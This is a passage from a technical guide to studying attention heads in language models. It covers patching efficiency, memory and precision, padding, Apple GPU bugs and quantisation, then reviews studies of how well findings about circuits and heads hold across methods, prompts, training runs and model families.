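    effect[layer] = (patched - ld_corrupt) / (ld_clean - ld_corrupt)
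```

The sweep now takes 12 calls instead of 144. The arithmetic is the same, but each call needs 12 times the memory for activations, which is still small at this sequence length. Every row has the same number of tokens, so the batch needs no padding.

**Restarting from the patched layer** avoids repeating work. A patch in layer 8 doesn't change the output of layers 0 to 7, so the researcher can save the residual stream before layer 8 and run only the last four layers. Patching one head index in each of the 12 layers in turn then takes 78 layer runs (12 + 11 + … + 1) instead of 144, or 54% as many. The causal mask allows a similar saving across positions. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to position 8, so the keys and values for those shared tokens can be cached, and each patched run processes only the last five tokens.

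Together the two shortcuts reduce the work to about a fifth, but both make mistakes more likely. Running layers by hand means passing each one the right mask and position information. Hugging Face's cache grows during a run, so every patch needs a fresh copy. With the cache, the hook also receives five positions instead of 14. Comparing a few patches with full runs will catch most of these errors.

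Screening heads with gradient estimates saves the most runs in a large experiment, but it can miss a head that would have shown an effect under real patching.

Some studies don't need the whole model. In a 12-layer model, for example, attention patterns in the first six layers don't depend on the last six. TransformerLens' *Releases* records that version 2.5.0 added a `first_n_layers` parameter for loading only part of a model. Larson lists it among the options that TransformerBridge dropped, along with `n_devices` for splitting a model over several GPUs. With a plain Hugging Face model, `model.transformer.h = model.transformer.h[:6]` removes the later layers after loading. The shortened model's logits are meaningless, so this works only for observing early heads.

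Running two experiments at once on one GPU is usually counterproductive, because each process loads its own copy of the model. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md* forbids contributors from running model checks in parallel because a single GPU runs out of memory.

### What fits on which machine

GPT-2 small fits on any machine that can run PyTorch. The table shows where larger models fit, counting only the weights.

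| Machine | Gemma-2-2b, 16 bits (5.2 GB) | Gemma-2-2b, 32 bits (10.5 GB) | Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits (16 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB consumer card | yes, with under 3 GB to spare | no | no |
| 12 GB consumer card | yes | only with short prompts | no |
| 16 GB T4 cloud GPU | yes | yes, with about 5 GB to spare | no |
| 24 GB consumer card | yes | yes | yes |
| Laptop processor, 16 GB of main memory | yes, slowly | if little else is running | no |

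The T4 is an older Nvidia card that Google's free Colab notebooks have long offered. It has no native support for bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which companies now train most models, so the researcher has to use float16 or 32 bits. Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and the activations of a model trained in bfloat16 may exceed this limit and become infinite. Running Gemma-2-2b in 32 bits avoids the problem, and the model fits on a T4 if the prompts are short. Free sessions can end without much notice, so it makes sense to write results to disk after every layer.

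Much larger models fit on the same card if their weights are stored at lower precision. An older version of Hugging Face's documentation reports fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with 4-bit weights on a 16 GB T4, one 1,024-token sequence at a time.

#### Running the model remotely

For models that don't fit on the laptop at all, nnsight can send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts open models for researchers. The user adds `remote=True` to the trace, and the server runs the code inside it and returns only the values marked with `.save()`. The laptop needs almost no memory for the model.

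Computing the logit difference inside the block, on the server, and saving only that result means each run sends a few bytes over the network. Saving all the logits of a 1,024-token prompt from a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary can send up to 1 GB per run. In a sweep, sending many patches in one request avoids waiting in the queue for each.

Remote execution also limits researchers to models that the service currently hosts, and they can't freely choose the number format or attention implementation. A later server update may change results slightly, so a paper that relies on remote execution should report the date of the runs and the library versions. For GPT-2 small or Gemma-2-2b, a local run is easier to check and repeat.

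### Telling rounding from a bug

Computers round almost every floating-point result, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Two correct programs for the same model therefore rarely produce identical logits. A wrong hook or a missing scale factor can also cause a small difference, so the size of the difference alone doesn't identify the cause.

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* states how far TransformerBridge and the original Hugging Face model normally differ in a single forward pass:

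| Number format | Attention | Largest normal difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | eager | 0.00005 (0.0001 or more is suspicious) |
| 32-bit | fused | 0.0005 |
| bfloat16 | eager | 0.01 |

These figures come from measurements in one codebase, but they are useful reference points for a hook that should change nothing, such as one that patches a run with itself.

The bfloat16 row compares two programs that both round to 16 bits, so it doesn't show that a 16-bit run gives logits within 0.01 of a 32-bit run. Bfloat16 has only eight significant binary digits, so it can represent only multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, and only multiples of 0.25 between 32 and 64. GPT-2's raw logits are often large negative numbers. If both names have logits between −32 and −64, the logit difference can only be a multiple of 0.25, and a patch that truly adds 0.1 will seem to add 0 or 0.25. With a gap of 6.6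 between the clean and corrupted runs, one step of 0.25 changes the normalised effect by almost 0.04, which is larger than the effects of most heads.

While keeping the model in 16 bits, the researcher can avoid part of this loss by converting the last normalised residual stream and the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John" to 32 bits before multiplying them. This does not remove the rounding inside the layers.

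The maintainers recommend rerunning both sides of a comparison in 64 bits (`dtype=torch.float64`). If the difference stays about the same size, it comes from a bug. If it comes from rounding, it shrinks by a factor of about 500 million ($2^{29}$), because a 64-bit number has 29 more binary digits of precision than a 32-bit one. A rounding difference of 0.0003, for example, would fall to roughly $6 \times 10^{-13}$.

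The 64-bit test needs 1 GB of memory for GPT-2 small's weights and about 21 GB for Gemma-2-2b's. Apple GPUs don't support 64-bit floating-point numbers, so on a Mac the test has to run on the CPU. The difference between the two programs' outputs may shrink less in Llama-style models, because the Hugging Face code converts to 32 bits inside their normalisation layers. The test also can't reveal a mistake that both programs share.

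If the difference is a bug, TransformerLens' guide recommends switching to 32-bit precision and eager attention, starting with a single token, and then finding the first layer where the two runs differ. A single token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so any difference at that length can't come from the queries, keys or mask. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the usual cause is a wrong number of key/value heads.

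Rounding can have a large effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks, because a tiny difference can change which networks are used. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the logit errors of one such model, Mixtral, in half precision. It recommends using higher precision and skipping the optional rewriting of the weights. The dense models in this range, such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b, don't have this problem.

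#### What precision costs

Higher precision can add little to the running time of a very small model. The *Numerical Stability* page for Bergson, a library that computes a separate gradient for each text, gives timings for 500 documents on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Pythia-160M took 31.2 seconds in bfloat16 and 35.4 seconds in full 32-bit precision, while the larger OLMo-2-1B took 45.5 and 131.8 seconds.

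With TF32, a setting that stores 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying, OLMo took 51.3 seconds. TF32 keeps about as many significant digits in each multiplication as float16, so its results don't count as full 32-bit results. Code copied from a training script may turn TF32 on without the user noticing. PyTorch's `torch.get_float32_matmul_precision()` returns the current setting, and "highest" means TF32 is off.

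### Padding and batches

Batching prompts of different lengths requires padding, which adds meaningless tokens to the shorter ones until all are equally long. If the padding is on the right, `logits[:, -1]` gives the prediction after a padding token for every shorter prompt. If it is on the left, the last position is the correct one to read, but the tokens of shorter prompts move to later positions. Two padding tokens shift "Mary" in the running example from position 1 to position 3, so a hook meant to edit "John" at position 3 edits "Mary" instead.

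GPT-2 has a further problem with left padding because it adds a position vector to every token. A plain call to the Hugging Face model counts positions from the left edge, padding included, so the researcher has to supply the right numbers:

```python
tok.pad_token, tok.padding_side = tok.eos_token, "left"
inputs = tok(prompts, return_tensors="pt", padding=True)
inputs["position_ids"] = (inputs["attention_mask"].cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
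```

In models that rotate queries and keys, attention depends on position only through the distance between tokens, so shifting every token equally changes the results only by rounding error. In every model, the attention mask must hide the padding, and averages for mean ablation must exclude it.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module* documents functions that handle padding. One treats only the unbroken run of padding tokens at the edge of a sequence as padding. This matters for GPT-2 because its end-of-text token often serves as padding but can also occur in real text. Another function counts positions from the first real token.

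Tools built on TransformerLens may still handle padding incorrectly. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the GitHub user louislichen described fixing a left-padding problem in TransformerLens with a proposed patch, then seeing batched and single-prompt outputs differ again in another tool that uses the library.

Even without padding, a prompt can give slightly different results alone than in a batch, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order. Bergson's developers found that some models' gradients for the same text changed depending on the batch, which they attribute to fused attention kernels. Their diagnostic tool tests padded and equal-length batches separately and reports which settings a model needs. Gradient-based estimates of patching effects could have the same problem, because they also need a gradient for each prompt.

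Grouping prompts by length avoids padding, and prompts from templates with single-token names often already have equal lengths. Running five prompts individually and then in a batch is a useful check before a long sweep. If a prompt's logit difference changes by more than about 0.001 between the two runs in 32-bit precision, padding or positions are the likely cause.

### Wrong results on Apple GPUs

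PyTorch uses Apple's GPUs through a backend called MPS (Metal Performance Shaders). In TransformerLens issue 1178, *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, the GitHub user pbalogh reported that GPT-2 small gave badly wrong results with MPS on a Mac mini with an M4 chip. pbalogh ran the same script on the CPU and the GPU, with the running example as the prompt.

| | Processor | Apple GPU |
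|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | under 0.01% |
| Probability of "John" | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Logit difference | +3.36 | −0.99 |
| Most likely next token | "Mary" | "the" |

PyTorch gave no error or warning, and the logits contained no infinities or invalid values. pbalogh had run about 100 patching experiments before noticing the problem. A logit difference of −0.99 is believable for a model that gets one prompt wrong. The probabilities are much more revealing, since near-zero values for both names mean the model isn't predicting either one.

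The cause is uncertain. pbalogh blames PyTorch's MPS backend and lists several operations with open reports of silent errors, but doesn't show which of them produced this result. One of the listed operations is GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs. The report covers one machine with PyTorch 2.8.0 and TransformerLens 2.17.0, so it isn't evidence that every Mac gives wrong answers.

In response, the maintainers changed TransformerLens' device-selection function so that it chooses MPS only if the user sets `TRANSFORMERLENS_ALLOW_MPS=1` and has a recent enough version of PyTorch. The testing guide describes the CPU default as protection against silent divergence on MPS. It also mentions remaining differences on MPS, for example in mixture-of-experts models and the layout of the key-value cache. The project's dedicated MPS tests use only a tiny model at 32 bits, so passing them is weak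 evidence that Gemma-2-2b runs correctly at 16 bits.

*Update locked PyTorch version to 2.10.0* (danra, June 2026) proposed a newer PyTorch version for the project, partly as a step towards using MPS by default again once the necessary fixes are in place.

This safeguard applies only when TransformerLens selects the device automatically. It didn't cover pbalogh's script, which set `device="mps"` explicitly, and it doesn't cover bare hooks on a Hugging Face model, which don't use TransformerLens.

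Other users have reported different faults:

- mistovek016, in *[Bug Report] Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, got gibberish from two Qwen1.5 chat models in float16 on a MacBook but normal text on an Nvidia GPU.
- jtang98 (2024), in *[MPS] Gradient error with LeakyRELU/Mish/GELU + .sum() on 1D and scalar tensors*, reported wrong gradients, which PyTorch's developers labelled as a silent error and have since closed.
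- *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes corrupted attention output on M1 chips but not on M2 or later.
- *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, another forum post, describes invalid values from the 16-bit softmax on large attention tensors.

The last fault is the least dangerous for research because invalid values spread through the model and are hard to miss. The gradient error would have been harder to notice, since a forward pass can be correct even when a gradient estimate is wrong.

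These faults depend on the chip, the operating system, the PyTorch version and the number format, so a computation that is correct on one Mac may be wrong on another. Setting `PYTORCH_ENABLE_MPS_FALLBACK=1` doesn't prevent them, because it moves only the operations that MPS lacks to the CPU. An operation that MPS supports but computes incorrectly still runs on the GPU.

The best way to catch device-specific errors is to run one prompt with a known answer on both the CPU and the GPU and compare the logits, not just the most likely token. At 32-bit precision, the logits should match to about three decimal places. The check takes seconds and is worth repeating after every PyTorch or macOS update. Experiments that use gradient estimates should compare the gradients too. If the results differ by more than that, GPT-2 small can run on the CPU alone.

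### Quantised weights

Quantisation stores weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Hugging Face's *bitsandbytes*, the documentation for a widely used quantisation library, claims that the 8-bit method halves memory use "without any performance degradation". That claim is about the quality of the model's output. Individual heads' effects may still change, because a model can give the same answers while its heads contribute in different proportions.

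Quantization also saves less memory on small models than the number of bits suggests. The library normally converts the matrices inside the layers but leaves the token embeddings at 16 bits. Gemma-2-2b's embeddings have 590 million parameters, so its weights shrink from 5.2 GB to about 3.2 GB at 8 bits and 2.2 GB at 4 bits, rather than to 2.6 and 1.3 GB. Hugging Face recommends measuring the real size with `model.get_memory_footprint()`.

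Quantising a model to 8 bits can make the rounding of one head's output depend on the other heads. The method rounds each matrix's input as well as its weights. It uses one scale for all the input entries at a token position and handles unusually large values separately at 16 bits. The output projection's input contains all the head outputs side by side, so they share a scale.

Suppose the largest entry at some position is 5 and belongs to head A, while head B has an entry of 0.10. The scale divides the range from zero to the largest entry into 127 steps, so each step is 5 / 127 ≈ 0.039, and B's entry rounds to three steps, or 0.118. If the researcher zeros head A and the largest remaining entry is 1, the step shrinks to 0.0079 and B's entry rounds to 13 steps, or 0.102. Head B's contribution has changed although its output $z$ hasn't. The error is small, but it means that removing one head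 no longer leaves the others' contributions unchanged.

The library's 4-bit format avoids this because it rounds only the weights, but it rounds them much more coarsely. In both formats, a pre-hook on the output projection still receives ordinary 16-bit head outputs. The check that adds up the heads needs extra work because `module.weight` contains packed integers.

Results from a quantised model may not hold for the original. If the claim is about the original, the researcher should patch the leading heads, and some apparently weak ones, in both versions on the same prompts and compare the effects. There is seldom a good reason to quantise a model under 3 billion parameters, since its 16-bit weights fit on an 8 GB card. TransformerBridge didn't support quantised loading when version 3.0 came out in April 2026, though Larson planned to add it within three months.

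### How small budgets limit conclusions

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, wrote in its introduction that a small model in a Colab notebook is enough for many important open problems. The arithmetic above supports his claim, at least for running the experiments. Small budgets harm the research when researchers leave things out to save time.

Head rankings are unreliable when they are based on too few prompts. If a head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its average effect is 0.07 with 20 prompts and 0.013 with 500. With 20 prompts, a head with a true effect of 0.05 is hard to tell from one with none. If 5% of inactive heads pass a threshold by chance, about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass even if all were inactive. Too few prompts may also explain why real patching did badly in Qwen2.5-0.5B in the benchmark by Mueller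 and colleagues.

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by testing every head on a few dozen prompts, then testing only the 20 with the largest effects on several hundred new prompts. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, using 50 prompts in the first round and 500 in the second takes 7,200 + 10,000 = 17,200 runs, compared with 72,000 for testing every head on 500 prompts. The first round may miss heads whose effects are weak or rare.

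Some behaviour can't be studied with short prompts. For example, a 14-token prompt can't show what Gemma 2's heads do at their 4,096-token attention limit. Saving all the attention weights for 4,096 tokens would take 7 GB at 16 bits, but a hook can keep only the last position's weights, which take 1.7 MB, and discard each layer's full table before the next layer runs. Memory is therefore less of a reason to keep prompts short, though longer ones still take more time.

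Most researchers also test only one trained copy of a model, though they could test several of GPT-2 small. Repeating the 42-minute sweep on the five Stanford retrainings would take three and a half hours on the assumed laptop. Doing the same for Gemma-2-2b would require training it again.

The hardest limit is that small models can't do many tasks. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, but this doesn't help much when the model's accuracy is barely above chance. Suppose a model scores 30% on questions with four options. If it can solve some questions and picks at random on the rest, it solves about 7 in 100 and gets another 23 right by chance. More than three quarters of the "correct" prompts would then be right by chance, and patching heads on those prompts would mostly show which heads affect a random choice. Running a larger model at 16-bit precision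 or choosing a simpler task is a better use of the same machine than adding more prompts of this kind.

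## How far findings about heads hold up

Most findings about heads are based on one trained model, one kind of prompt and one method. Changing any of the three can change the conclusion, sometimes more because of the method than the head.

### When methods disagree about the same heads

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether the heads that attend to the right word are also the heads a model's predictions depend on. Xu used three models with about a billion parameters active per token, Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, and OLMoE, the last of which is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. Xu chose groups of heads by where they attend, mean-ablated each group, and measured how often the correct word was still the model's top prediction. For the two five-head groups specific to the indirect-object task, Xu also ablated ten random sets of five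 heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with ± marking the standard deviation over the random sets.

| Heads ablated | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| five that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| random heads from the same layers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| five that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
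| random heads from the same layers | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |

The top head in Pythia-1B's first group puts about 20 times as much attention on the correct name as on any mention of the other name. Its attention pattern is that of a name mover, yet removing it and four similar heads slightly improves the model. Xu concludes that earlier layers have already computed the answer and that these heads only reflect it.

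In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about the same task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a range that includes Pythia-1B. They found that name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step of the circuit.

The two studies measure different things. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose output passed a test and whose ablation lowered the logit difference. They then used path patching, which largely excludes compensation by later heads. Xu selected heads by attention alone and let the whole model recompute. Only Xu's method would therefore select a head that attends to "Mary" without copying the name. A head whose loss later heads can make up for would look important only under Tigges and colleagues' method.

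Xu's own results suggest that compensation is part of the explanation. If the two five-head groups in Pythia-1B acted independently, removing both would lower the score by about 33 − 7 = 26 points. It actually lowers it by 53, and the logit difference falls from 4.00 to −0.47. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier layers having already determined the answer, so it seems premature to dismiss the name movers.

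In OLMoE, the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name leaves accuracy about the same but cuts the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the correct name usually still ranks above the other name, but by a much smaller margin. The 26-point gain from removing previous-token heads is also hard to interpret. OLMoE's baseline accuracy is low mainly because some other word outranks both names on about 41% of prompts, which is unrelated to the choice between the names. The ablation may simply have made those other words less likely.

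Attention was even more misleading on prompts like "Mary lives in Rome. John lives in Paris. Mary lives in". Xu took the five heads in Pythia-1B that seemed to look up the right city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. They attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one, and four of them attended mainly to the first token. When Xu excluded such first-token heads from the selection, removing the resulting group lowered accuracy by 16 points. In OLMo-1B, the same filter excluded the useful heads. Ablating OLMo's five selected heads one at a time showed that three improved accuracy, one reduced it and one had no effect, differences that were hidden when the heads were ablated as a group.

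The table lists some common conflicts and a sensible next experiment for each.

| Results that seem to conflict | Likely reasons | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The head attends to the relevant word, but ablating it changes nothing | It writes nothing useful, or other components compensate | Direct logit attribution, then ablation with suspected backups already off |
| Ablation has a large effect, but attribution is near zero | The head works through a later head | Path patching into later queries, keys and values |
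| Zeroing has a large effect, but patching between two prompts has none | Both prompts need what the head writes, or zero is an unnatural value | Mean ablation, and a prompt pair that differs in more ways |
| The logit difference falls, but accuracy doesn't | The correct word had a wide lead | Report both, along with the answer's probability |

### Is a head the right unit?

A single head can do several unrelated jobs, like the line-break head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that also joins the parts of split words. Ablating such a head removes all its jobs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that 14 MLPs and three heads in Llama-3.2-3B belonged to the circuits for all six of its tasks. One of these heads, 4.10, was an attention sink, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Two tasks can use different information in the same head, so comparing their lists of heads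 can make them look more alike than they are.

The opposite problem occurs when many heads share one function. Gupta and colleagues studied misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. Patching the eight most important heads of each model reversed 69 to 92% of the cue-induced errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

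Wessel tried replacing a whole group of heads in Gemma-2-2b with one vector. The vector was the sum of what 29 heads wrote on ten-example prompts, multiplied by 25. Adding it at layer 12, on prompts with no examples, raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 1% to 86%. With the seven induction heads switched off, ABA accuracy was still 65% and ABB accuracy didn't fall. With the nine retrieval heads switched off, ABA accuracy dropped to 13%. The retrieval heads therefore depend more on what is in the residual stream than on which heads put it there. This conclusion calls for caution because the induction heads never write anything as large as the scaled vector.

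One alternative is to study directions within a head. If $\theta$ is a direction of length 1 in the space of the head's output, a patch can replace only the part along it:

$$z' = z + \bigl((z_{\text{saved}} - z)\cdot\theta\bigr)\,\theta$$

For example, if $z = (3, 1)$, $z_{\text{saved}} = (-1, 5)$ and $\theta = (1, 0)$, the result is $(-1, 1)$. The second entry, which the model might use for something else, doesn't change. Researchers often find $\theta$ by training it to produce the desired change in the model's answer. As Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a direction can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that the direction still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Both can be right, because a direction can control the model's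 behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't use on its own.

Another alternative is to use the features that a sparse autoencoder learns, though so far the gain over simpler units looks modest. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task than circuits made of heads and MLPs, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. In preliminary results for Gemma-2-2b, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

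The best argument for studying heads is that they are already part of the model's architecture. Each head has its own attention weights, and the outputs of the heads in an attention layer add up exactly to the layer's output. Researchers don't have to train a direction or an autoencoder first and then check whether the result is an artifact of that training. Heads are useful for finding where something happens in the model, but they are often too coarse to describe what happens there.

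### Redundancy and the factual-retrieval study

Self-repair shows that a model can partly replace a missing head. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for complete alternative routes to the same fact, a stronger form of redundancy. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each on 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

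Their method works on whole layers, at the tokens that name the person or thing:

1. Copy the name's activations after some layer into all later layers, so that no further processing of the name takes place. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the normal route.
2. Starting from the embeddings, skip as many layers as possible. A skipped layer gets activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so it can't supply anything about Merkel. If the answer survives, the model didn't need that layer.
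3. Repeat the jump from each layer reached until the route is complete.
4. Search again without requiring the route to end where the normal one does.

| Average over prompts, unless a percentage | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer where the normal route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the normal route, with the embedding as one | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Normal routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
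| Prompts with a different, alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the alternative route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps in the alternative route | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, combining the early steps of the normal route with the later steps of the alternative one also worked. Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer stores a fact and that the usual view that particular MLPs store facts is too simple. The evidence for several steps is strong in both models, but the evidence for skipping is weaker in Llama, where two thirds of the normal routes skip nothing.

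Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a model ever takes the alternative route by itself. The route may be a leftover from training that works only when someone forces the model to use it. Its depth also depends on the method. In Llama, the route ended around layer 18, not 14, when the skipped layers received an earlier state of the same name instead of another person's activations.

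Localisation is still useful despite this redundancy. Overwriting the name's activations after the end of the normal route broke the answer in more than 99% of cases in both models, so the fact had to pass through those tokens, even though it could reach them in more than one way. The study didn't test individual heads, but if a model can do without a whole layer, it can do without any one head in that layer. This is another reason to remove heads in groups as well as one at a time.

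### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Redundancy concerns how the model works. Identifiability concerns whether the evidence can single out one explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues studied this question in networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler operations:

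$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B), \qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

Researchers in one study removed neurons and connections from a network in every combination and found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each sub-network's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways that fitted all the activations.

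Starting from the algorithm instead of the network didn't identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each placement of those values by swapping activations between inputs, much as in activation patching, and checking that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

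The problem grew with network size, as the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks.

These networks have no attention. The counts also overstate the number of rival explanations. For example, adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. The tests could also be stricter because, unlike the tests of the indirect-object circuit, they don't check for completeness. Méloux and colleagues suggest criteria that also require a reason for each component left out.

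XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so no new input can separate two algorithms that both compute it. A language model can always be tested on new sentences. For example, two accounts of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" may agree on every sentence in the dataset but disagree about a new sentence that mentions Mary twice.

The measurements themselves remain valid. For example, once a researcher specifies the model, the prompts and the replacement value, the drop in logit difference from ablating head 9.9 has one correct value. The problem affects the further claim that a particular circuit is the only explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model may not need that claim, as Méloux and colleagues also say.

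### From one set of prompts to another

Circuits can change considerably when the prompts change, which *Certified Circuits* (2026) calls a core limitation of circuit discovery. The heads with the strongest effects tend to vary less.

Wessel ranked heads separately for prompts with one to ten examples. In Gemma-2-2b, four or five of the top five induction heads stayed in the top five from one number of examples to the next, as did four or five of the top five retrieval heads. The rankings were less stable in Qwen3-4B, where only one of the top five induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, though four of the top ten stayed in the top ten. Gupta and colleagues ran a harder test by selecting heads without using one of their four kinds of misleading cue. In the two models they tried, intervening on the selected heads still reversed 60 to 98% of the errors caused by the omitted kind.

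### From one training run to another

We have no reason to expect head 9.6 to do the same job in two separately trained models, because a head's number within its layer is only a label. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.6 and 9.9, including their blocks of the output projection, would not change what the model computes. Comparing training runs therefore requires matching heads by what they do.

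In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 random seeds for each of the models with two, four or eight layers and five for each version of GPT-2 small. For every head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs, using the cosine similarity between their attention weights. They defined the head's stability as the average of these best-match similarities.

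Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers were more stable than those in middle layers. In one eight-layer model, the average stability score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. Stability fell on longer prompts and rose when they trained the deeper models with AdamW, a standard optimiser that also keeps weights from growing too large. In the later layers, ablating the unstable heads tended to have a larger effect, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with a different kind of similarity, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

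Two heads can get a high similarity score just because both attend mostly to the first token. Suppose each gives that token 0.9 of its attention, and one gives the remaining 0.1 to the second token while the other gives it to the third. Their similarity is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, even if only the remaining 0.1 matters to what each head does. The score also doesn't measure what a head writes to the residual stream. It is good evidence that middle-layer attention varies between runs, but much weaker evidence about whether the models solve tasks in different ways. The best check is to repeat the intervention, as in the comparison of GPT-2 small with its five Stanford retrainings.

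### From one size or family to another

Tigges and colleagues (2024) were the most optimistic about how far findings about heads hold up. They tracked how Pythia models performed four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 lost its successor behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it. Despite these changes, the model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

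They then checked whether three steps of the indirect-object circuit stayed in place: name movers and copy-suppression heads affecting the answer, S-inhibition heads affecting the name movers, and induction and duplicate-token heads affecting the S-inhibition heads. The selected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, at every checkpoint and in every model size they tested, so the function persisted even though the particular heads performing it changed.

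The circuits still differed between models. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. Copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right one's. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. Pythia models share the same design and training data, so they are about the easiest case for findings to transfer from one model to another. Tigges and colleagues warned that results might differ on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

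Later comparisons between model families have given mixed results. Induction circuits appear in almost every family. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lists induction circuits made up of 3 of 128 heads in Pythia-1B, 3 of 256 in OLMo-1B, 4 of 256 in OLMoE and 11 of 384 in Pythia-410M, although the counts depend on the threshold. The three-stage account of rule learning that Wessel tested also holds up in Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

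Xu found that the most important kind of head differed between models on more complicated tasks, but overstates the difference by arguing that no two of 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group with a comparable effect. On the "lives in" task, previous-token heads were the most important group in both OLMo-1B and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. Selecting heads by attention alone may also create some of the variation, for the reasons given earlier.

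There is less evidence about much larger models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) describes the results of a 2023 test on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, as mixed. It also cites later work that found circuits in larger models denser and harder to isolate.

#### How the MLP design changes attention

Differences between families may partly come from parts of the model other than attention. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers that differed only in the MLP, with five seeds for each design. All designs learned the main task, which was to add 7 to a three-digit number and carry digits correctly. Smithline and Mascioli then zeroed the MLP's output to see how much attention could do alone.

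| MLP design | Output digits correct without the MLP |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 11.9 ± 3.6% |
| ordinary, a quarter as wide | 23.7 ± 5.3% |
| four experts, one per token | 44.3 ± 12.5% |
| four experts, with a random fixed choice of expert | 49.1 ± 9.5% |
| four experts, two per token | 18.7% |
| gated | 9.7 ± 2.4% |

Guessing gets about 10% of the digits right. Attention alone did little better than guessing in the model with an ordinary MLP, but it got nearly half the digits right in the mixture-of-experts model. Part of the difference came from giving each token a narrower MLP, and the rest from splitting the tokens among several experts. Choosing the experts at random worked about as well as learning which to use.

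The effect was much smaller on modular addition (7.5% against 1.3%) and absent on a counting task. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that these figures carry over to large language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that heads found in OLMo will have the same functions in OLMoE, even if the two models' attention layers look similar. Gating alone didn't shift computation into attention in these experiments. This is more reassuring for the models in this range, since Gemma 2 and Qwen3 use gated MLPs and GPT-2 doesn't.

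### Statistical practice

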